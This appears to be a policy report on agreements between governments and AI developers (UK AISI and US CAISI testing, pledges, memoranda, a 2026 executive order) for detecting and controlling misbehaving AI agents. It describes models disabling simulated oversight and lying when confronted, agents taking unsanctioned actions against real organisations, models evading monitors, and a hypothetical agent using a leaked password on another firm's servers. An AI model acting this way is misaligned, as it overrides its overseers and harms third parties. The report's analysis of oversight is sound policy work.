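# Agreements between governments and AI developers for controlling misbehaving AI systems

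## What the agreements are for and what forms they take

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made a series of arrangements, most of them voluntary, to detect when an AI model does something nobody authorised and to bring it back under control. Some are a single page of promises, and a few are laws that a public authority can enforce. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. AI safety institutes, public bodies that test these models and study their risks, do most of the work for governments. They include the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses the older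 initials.

### Misuse, misbehaviour and loss of control

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A person sets the goal, and the agent chooses the steps. Developers train the model by rewarding results that score well rather than by programming each step, so they cannot fully predict what tendencies it will learn.

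*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes two ways in which this goes wrong. Sometimes the goal is a poor stand-in for what people wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Sometimes the model learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place.

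Neither failure matters much in a game, but an agent with a network connection may find that the quickest way to meet its target is to enter a computer that nobody told it to enter. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then made false statements when researchers confronted them. Misbehaviour here means action beyond what the developer or user authorised. The press often calls models that misbehave "rogue".

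Misuse differs from misbehaviour in that a person wants the harm and the model does what they ask, such as writing malware or a fraudulent email. The usual defences against misuse are training the model to refuse, vetting users and watching for suspicious requests. These do not carry over well to misbehaviour. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the AI Security Institute assigns misuse and loss of control to separate research teams, and notes that safeguards against misuse are not designed to resist a model that tries to subvert them.

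Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either category. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them and does something that neither the developer nor the user wanted. In October 2026, three US agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An attacker's instruction still counts as an instruction, so a prompt injection is not in itself a control incident. Applying this definition requires knowing everything the agent read before it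 acted, and usually only the company running the agent has that record.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They explicitly distinguish this from the unintended behaviour that models already show. Such a loss of control would require a model that has the necessary capabilities and a tendency to use them against its overseers, in a setting that gives it the access to do so. Experts disagree widely on how likely that is.

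In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. That judgement is now dated, because it rests on evidence published before December 2025, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under their definition, though, such an intrusion is still misbehaviour rather than loss of control as long as people can shut the agents down. Public usage is looser. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

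### What each side has that the other lacks

The developer holds the model, the logs of what it did, and the means to switch it off. A government without the developer's help sees roughly what a paying customer sees. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now AISI, acknowledged that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that no government or other outsider could verify the results.

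Outside evaluators need specific kinds of access that a chatbot subscription doesn't provide. When OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four independent evaluators work inside the company, IT Pro reported that the access offered included model checkpoints (copies saved at stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run a copy. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall such a model after release. An agreement with its developer can still secure information and early testing, but not a shutdown.

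Developers also have reasons to cooperate. Some tests need classified knowledge, and a company that wants to know whether its model gives useful help with a weapon may have no staff who are allowed to know the right answer. The UK government's founding paper states more generally that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. A favourable result from a public body with no commercial interest is also more credible than the company's own. Cooperation can also help developers learn of threats, because competition law and trade secrecy limit what rival firms can tell one another. The UK government offered its institute as a trusted go-between.

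Political pressure also encourages these agreements. OpenAI linked its evaluator agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and five other companies had signed in September 2026.

The two sides' interests still differ. A developer may lose time, sales or secrets by disclosing honestly, and it has the most to lose from handing over its logs when the government most wants them. How well an agreement works therefore depends a good deal on what happens if the developer refuses.

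### From pledge to statutory duty

The weakest form is the public pledge, in which a company announces what it will do but nobody gains the right to enforce it. When the White House obtained its first set of pledges, Fortune (2023) observed that some called for outside oversight without detailing who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. A company that breaks a pledge mainly risks embarrassment. A consumer-protection agency could conceivably treat the broken promise as deception of customers, but it would be enforcing the law on deception, not the pledge itself, and would have to prove the deception. The Accord is also a pledge of this kind. President Trump called it morally binding, and according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, it creates no enforceable federal requirements.

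A memorandum of understanding is usually not a contract, even though two named parties sign it. For example, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says in its section on technical information that the cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing information with AISI, and it ends by stating that it is voluntary and not legally binding. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* contains the same statement. The Australian Government (2026) described its memorandum with Anthropic as a statement of "shared understanding and intent". Either side can let such a document lapse without penalty. In practice, a memorandum lists the subjects on which officials and company staff intend to work together, and either side can cite it when the other stops responding.

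Under a testing agreement, a developer lets a government body examine its models, often before public release. This form produces findings because outsiders can run the model. An agreement may include binding terms, such as confidentiality, and still leave the developer free to decide whether to submit its next model for testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. AISI had no power to require testing. The UK government had set it up as a research body, stating that it was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions.

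A code of practice under a law combines a voluntary agreement with a binding duty. The legislature imposes the duty in general terms, and the code sets out in detail one way to meet it. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI works this way under the EU's AI Act. A developer that declines to sign the code is still subject to the Act and must show that it complies by some other route. The European Commission enforces the Act and can impose fines.

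A statutory duty requires a developer to report, publish or allow inspections, whether or not it consents. If the developer does not comply, a regulator or attorney general can seek penalties or a court order. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described most AI risk management as still voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions starting to write parts of it into law.

This ranking is based on who can compel whom, and is a poor guide to how much a government learns. A statute covers only what its drafters thought to name, and a company can comply by filing a thin report on time. A willing developer under a non-binding agreement may show an institute far more, but it can stop cooperating, perhaps just when the government needs the information.

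### Four questions and an invented incident

Arrangements differ in who looks for misbehaviour, whom the developer must tell and how soon, who can stop the model, and who checks the repair. These differences distinguish them better than their titles do.

Suppose a developer sets an agent to work overnight, inside the company, on making a piece of software run faster. The agent needs more processors. It comes across a password that an engineer left in a configuration file, uses it to log in to the servers of a former customer, a haulage firm, and runs its tests there for nine hours. Nobody told it to use those servers. Nobody gets hurt, and the firm's only loss is a larger computing bill.

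Whether anyone notices depends first on what people are checking. A monitor that screens customers' requests for misuse will find nothing, because no customer made a bad request. A government institute might have found the tendency in testing, but not if its agreement covers only models on their way to release and this one was still in internal use. The haulage firm may be the first to find out, when it sees its bill.

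The next step is to notify people, most urgently the haulage firm, which can change the password the same day. A pledge to "share information" would allow the developer to call the firm immediately or publish a blog post months later. A memorandum might name an official to call without requiring the developer to call. A statute can set a deadline in hours or days, but it also has to define what counts as an incident, and that definition could easily exclude a nine-hour overrun on someone else's computing bill.

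If someone at the developer is awake, the developer can easily stop the agent by ending its process and withdrawing its access. The haulage firm can block only its own servers. An official can ask the developer to stop the agent, but can order it to do so only if a law grants that power.

It is hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If the developer retrains the agent and reports that it no longer uses passwords it finds, the report may be true, or the agent may still use them in ways the monitor misses. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising unwanted behaviour can produce models whose outputs evade monitoring. The obvious remedy is to have someone who did not make the repair check it, with access to the new model and its logs.

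The US agencies' ten practices of October 2026 address many of these issues. They fall into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report) and include building ways to cut an agent off quickly and bringing in independent external auditors. The agencies advise waiting to restart work until the company's own leadership is satisfied.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The history of these agreements starts in July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets them out in full. The companies promised to have internal and outside experts test their models, to work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other commitments covered labels for AI-generated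 audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Most of these promises were aimed at misuse and social harm. Misbehaviour appears in the list of things testers should examine, which includes the effects of giving a model tools and its capacity to copy itself. Two limits on scope matter more in hindsight than they probably did then. Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4 and all other models already released. The detailed promise on testing applied to major public releases, so it did not clearly cover a model used only inside the company.

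Four months later, the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading developers endorsed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement on testing the next generation of models. It makes developers responsible for testing and gives governments a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also test frontier models, before and after deployment. In its press release, the UK government described this as a move away from leaving companies alone to determine whether their models were safe. That description fits the principle, but the participants only "recognised", "acknowledged" and "planned", and no company committed to providing a particular model by a particular date. No Chinese developer took part in the statement.

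The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, had signed a common set of promises at the Seoul summit. The UK government had added further names by February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sets out the promises, went an important step further than the earlier pledges by having each company promise to publish a safety framework. The framework was to state the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the company was not to develop or deploy the model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies also agreed to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, so the commitments cover models the public has never seen.

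But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether it has crossed them. Each company must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in that judgement.

| | White House, July 2023 | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for misbehaviour | The company and outside experts, for major public releases | Developers, with external tests before and after deployment | The company, from training onwards; outsiders as appropriate |
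| Whom the developer must tell, and how soon | The public, through reports on new models; companies and governments, through a forum; no deadline for incidents | No reporting duty; governments plan to share test results with one another | The public, through its framework; home governments in more detail, as appropriate; no deadline for incidents |
| Who can stop the model | No provision | No provision | The company, under its own thresholds |
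| Who checks the repair | No provision | No provision, though later tests might do so | The company, which reviews its own safeguards |

The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul text in the UK government's announcement and said it would "obviously" need to be accompanied by other regulatory measures.

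## The United Kingdom's agreements with developers

At the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, also announced AISI, the institute that would do Britain's share of the testing. The idea came from his Downing Street meeting earlier in 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. AISI therefore began with the goodwill of the companies it most needed to test, and it has depended on it ever since.

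The government signed public memoranda with the three companies in 2025, but neither side has published the terms on which AISI can run a particular model. Outsiders have learned about those terms from blog posts, ministers' answers in Parliament and a dispute that began in September 2026.

### The memoranda of 2025

The memorandum with Anthropic, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed in February 2025, is mostly about using AI in public services. In one clause, which concerns AISI, the government and Anthropic agree to "continue their research collaboration" on AI systems' capabilities and security risks, and to work together to reduce those risks. Nothing else in the UK government's text concerns testing, and the word "continue" suggests that the working arrangement already existed elsewhere.

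OpenAI's July 2025 memorandum with the UK government has sections on adoption, data centres and security. The firmest commitment in the security section is that the two sides "will collaborate" to understand and mitigate risks. This collaboration may include safety research, joint work on safeguards and the information-sharing programme.

Google DeepMind went further in December. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department, the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It also agrees to exchange information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), describes the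 deal as an expanded partnership focused on foundational security and safety research.

The memorandum doesn't define "priority", so it is hard to say how much Google has promised. Google could give AISI a model three months or three days before launch, with its safeguards on or off, and claim to have kept its word. "Frontier models" might include models that Google uses only internally, but Google would decide whether it does.

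The government promises little in return beyond joint work, and all three agreements keep future purchasing decisions separate. Still, the companies gain a working relationship with a large customer. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic described the project as building on its memorandum. DSIT, which housed the testers, was therefore also buying from a company they test. Only the Google DeepMind agreement mentions conflicts of interest, and only in connection with procurement.

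| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer undertakes on security | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and risks | Collaboration on risks, possibly including information sharing, safety research and work on safeguards | Priority technical access to frontier models, more exchange of technical information, joint research |
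| What the government undertakes | Joint work on public services and security research | Joint work on adoption, infrastructure and security risks | Joint work on public services, science and security research |
| Misbehaving models and monitoring | No clause | No clause | No clause, though emerging security risks are a subject for exchange |
| Confidentiality | No clause | No clause | Compliance with data-privacy law; nothing on trade secrets |
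| Ending the agreement | No fixed term or exit procedure | No fixed term or exit procedure | 36 months from the last signature; no procedure for leaving early |
| Legal force | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding |

The memoranda are not binding, which helps explain some of these gaps. A non-binding document has little need for an exit clause. Confidentiality terms are useful only if someone can enforce them, so they belong in a contract. Each memorandum allows for such a contract by stating that it is "without prejudice" to binding agreements.

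The agreement's omission of misbehaving models is harder to excuse. The government and Google DeepMind could have named a contact on each side and set a target, in hours or days, for reporting incidents, without creating any legal liability. The agreement does include other specific plans, such as Google DeepMind's intention to base a version of its Gemini model on the English national curriculum.

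### From the offer of a model to the findings

AISI cannot demand access to a model, so it tests one only when the developer agrees to make it available. In October 2025 an MP asked the government to assess the effect of making pre-deployment testing mandatory. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that AISI tests models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023.

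The developer then decides how much access to give. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Those details save testers a lot of guesswork, because someone who knows how the safeguards fit together can attack each one in turn and tell the company which of them failed. This is harder with an ordinary chatbot, where a tester whose dangerous request is refused can't easily tell whether the model itself declined or a separate filter blocked it.

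AISI next runs the model under conditions that ordinary customers don't get. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, its cyber tests deliberately disable some safety filters and allow access to the open internet, to find out what the model can do. Testers also repeat the same task, since an agent may behave well on one attempt and badly on the next. In July 2026 they ran a single cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A government that runs such tests therefore shares some of the developer's problem of containing the model.

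The company receives the findings and can fix the weaknesses before or after release. AISI and CAISI have jointly helped Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix vulnerabilities, and both companies later published accounts of the work. AISI also lists informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments as part of its work, so officials can learn of findings that are not made public.

The company then decides whether to release the model. None of the three memoranda sets a minimum testing period, requires the company to wait for the results, or obliges it to fix any problems AISI finds.

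The British arrangement for looking for misbehaviour is fairly good. AISI has skilled staff and, when the developer cooperates, far better access than a customer. But it sees only what developers bring to it. If the developer of the overnight agent that borrowed a haulage firm's servers had never offered AISI the model, AISI would have had nothing to test, and nothing in the memoranda would have obliged the developer to tell AISI, ministers or the haulage firm what had happened. Only the developer could have stopped the agent. AISI might have checked the repair afterwards, but only if the developer had told it about the problem and handed over the new version.

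After the intrusion at Hugging Face, a UK parliamentary committee chair asked the government, in a published letter dated 4 September 2026, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same month, however, the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

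According to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting, US authorities acted after finding a jailbreak (a way around the models' built-in safeguards), and Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September and offered it only to approved partners. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) did not get to test the model first, which had not happened before with an Anthropic model. IT Pro, citing the Financial Times, added in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that similar American organisations did get access.

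Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. Minval Politika also relays what a British government source said, that some officials suspected the US government of asking Anthropic to hold the model back. Nobody had confirmed this at the time.

On 9 September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered a question in the Commons about the report. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, he agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said that it could also help to keep the country safe. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release the previous week, and that Britain would go on testing the most advanced models because "these risks do not stop at national borders".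 The Astra test showed that American developers had not shut AISI out altogether, but it couldn't make up for the missing test of Mythos, because officials can learn little about one company's model by testing another's.

AISI was under pressure from Parliament too. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, had been asking for a meeting since July. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had taken almost two months to answer and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. Later that month, in a letter to Byrne from which Kelly quoted, de Zoete acknowledged that Anthropic had not supplied Mythos 5.1. Previously, the public had only unnamed officials as a source for this.

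On 24 September Politico reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new models before AISI did. Kelly reported the next day that this affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Allies could review the models afterwards, but pre-deployment testing is meant to find problems while the developer can still fix them before release. If the American review lasts until the launch date, the British review comes too late to do that.

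The two governments had an agreement with each other that might have helped, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology. In it, they agreed to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI, including work on understanding the most advanced models. The passage on the two institutes covers standards, research and staff exchanges, but it doesn't entitle either institute to see a model that the other has seen.

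Reports that AISI had its access back appeared seventeen days after Politico's story. If a US request caused the loss of access, the episode exposed a weakness that stronger wording in the memoranda could not have fixed. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to cooperate with AISI, they could have held their models back because the US government can restrict their exports.

### The November letter and the Manchester Compact

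In a letter dated 29 November, AISI's directors warned the prime minister about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. AISI published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors argued that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

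Burnham read the directors' main conclusion to the Commons Liaison Committee the same day. The directors believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that they "remain highly uncertain".

IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes some of the research behind the warning. AISI had found that the length of cyber task an AI system could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. This is good evidence that capabilities are growing quickly, at least in cybersecurity, but it doesn't measure how well people can control these systems. To conclude that control will be lost, you also have to assume that safety methods won't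 keep up. In the passages quoted, the directors worry about this because they lack evidence that the methods will work, not because anyone has shown that they will fail. That lack of evidence may still be enough reason for a government to act early.

Burnham responded with a plan for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, built on four guardrails set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

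1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and out of the reach of bad actors.

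The first three cover much of what the British memoranda leave out. The promise of quick incident reports is the most useful addition, though Burnham didn't say how quick. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but 10 Downing Street describes it as covering essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. On that description, a hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the agent's developer would not, unless it also ran a service the bill covers.

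The guardrails are also vague about who intervenes. A developer that can switch off its own model satisfies the first one, and so does a regulator that can order the developer to switch it off. These are very different systems, so governments that disagree about regulation could agree to the same wording.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham hopes for agreement on the compact at the leaders' summit in November 2027. He conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. In the meantime, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. This is roughly the same arrangement they had before. He has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

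The chief obstacle to Burnham's proposed compact is the US government. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, carrying an Associated Press report, contrasted his proposal with President Trump's view that AI needs no international guardrails. A compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had called in September for a multinational treaty on the development of superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability), which would be firmer than a compact. A treaty would face the same obstacle, probably sooner.

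### Consent and compulsion

Labour came to power in 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece in favour of such a law, pointed out that more than a year later the government had introduced no bill. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Narayan, by then AI minister, was still defending the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation.

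The argument for relying on consent is that a willing developer may show AISI more than any statute would specify. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, provided unpublished tools and details of their safeguards. A company has good reason to offer such material if it expects AISI to find flaws it has missed. Engineers may also speak less freely to a tester whose notes could be used in an enforcement case.

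This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. AISI and the companies all have reasons to praise the partnership, and Britain has never tried a compulsory system to compare it with. Parliament could also combine law with cooperation by requiring developers to report incidents and give notice of new models, while leaving the deeper technical work to voluntary agreement.

The Mythos 5.1 launch is a strong argument against relying on developers' consent. Anthropic could leave AISI out without getting anyone's permission in Britain or explaining its decision publicly. Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

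That would give the government some leverage, since developers presumably want British customers. But it would have done less in September than its supporters might hope, because a condition on operating in Britain applies to models that a company wants to sell there, and Mythos 5.1 went at first only to vetted American organisations, according to Minval Politika. If the US government forbids a developer to show a model to foreigners, a British statute can keep the model off the British market but can't get it to AISI's testers. British law could do more about incidents, because developers can be required to report them without handing over the model.

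The government has not committed to moving beyond non-binding agreements. When an MP asked about doing so, the minister listed existing measures, according to Westminster Brief. These included rules that apply where AI systems are used and new powers over illegal content from chatbots. Neither gives AISI a right to examine a model. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

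Byrne has since tested the companies' goodwill. In October METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but the published version had passages blacked out. Byrne asked Anthropic for the full text. The company refused on 4 December, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could speed up other developers' work. The second reason has some weight, since people worried about AI safety want to avoid a faster race, but it is a reason against publication. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that his committee could read the report in confidence. His letter asks for a copy by 11 December but cites no power to require one.

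## United States agreements for testing models before release

In the United States, as in the United Kingdom, a government institute tests frontier models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has had testing agreements with developers since August 2024. In June 2026, President Trump added a second, partly secret process through which companies can voluntarily show new models to the government.

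### From two companies to five

The first agreements date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute a framework for receiving "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies also planned to research how to measure and reduce safety risks. The institute intended to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

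In 2024 developers also had to share safety test results with the federal government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), the Trump administration cancelled this requirement after repealing President Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of the new term. The voluntary agreements remained in place. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI.

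On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta, which also develops frontier models, appears in neither the 2024 notice nor this one.

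NIST didn't explain what had changed in the renegotiation, but the two notices differ in emphasis. The first is about safety. The 2026 notice lists information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities and international competition, and it doesn't use the word "safety" or mention Britain. Press notices are weak evidence of what an agreement contains, and the new agreements may well keep the earlier research on safety risks. Still, CAISI has limited staff, so the stated aims probably influence what they test first.

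### What happens in a test

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets the agency's testers, like AISI's, find out what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do.

Testing a model without its safeguards is better suited to studying misuse than misbehaviour, because customers will get a different version and the test version may act differently as an agent. To find out whether the finished product accesses other people's computers without permission, testers need to run it with its usual tools and monitoring. The agreements allow this because they also cover tests after release.

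CAISI doesn't have all the expertise that testing requires. For example, a nuclear scientist at an Energy Department laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about radioactive material is accurate enough to be dangerous, which most software testers can't. In November 2024 CAISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. The agreements support testing in classified environments.

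The taskforce's announced subjects are nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. These mainly concern what a hostile person or state could do with a model. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include loss of control.

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, so the agreements are in use. NIST did not say in its notice how many tests took place before release, which companies' models CAISI tested, or how often a finding led a developer to change anything.

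The notices also omit most of the terms, including how long CAISI has with a model before release and what makes a model "major". They don't cover whether a company must wait for the test results, which officials can read them, what the company can keep confidential, how either side can leave the agreement, or how incidents are reported. The agreements themselves might cover some of this, but outsiders can't hold either side to unpublished terms.

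### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. The White House then drafted an order on such models. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that the original draft called on developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly postponed the signing after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June allows for access up to 30 days before release.

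The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to do two things:

1. Develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. Design a voluntary framework through which developers can find out whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

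The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead this work. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, but was mediocre at finding software flaws, would fall outside the definition. Developers can't work out for themselves whether a model meets the threshold, because the benchmarks are secret. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that a company building a model with significant cyber capabilities should expect to have to ask the government.

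The 30-day review is weaker than it sounds because 30 days is the maximum, so a company could give the government one day and still comply with the wording. The period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", a term the order does not define, rather than at the public launch. If a company releases a model to selected partners first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the government sees it before they do. If the model never leaves the company, there is no release date to count back from. A developer could still ask for an assessment of such a model, since the framework covers models "under development", but the order sets no time for doing so.

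Trump's order also bars using its section on frontier models to require a licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part. A company that takes part doesn't have to wait for a favourable result or fix what the reviewers find.

The ban on licensing, however, only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into that section of the order. It doesn't remove powers they have from elsewhere. That same month, for example, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying that the company had addressed the government's concerns. Any developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework would have known about the restrictions. The prospect of another ban may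 do more than anything in the order to persuade companies to cooperate, which makes it harder to regard the framework as fully voluntary.

### The framework that the White House kept private

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but gave no details about its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

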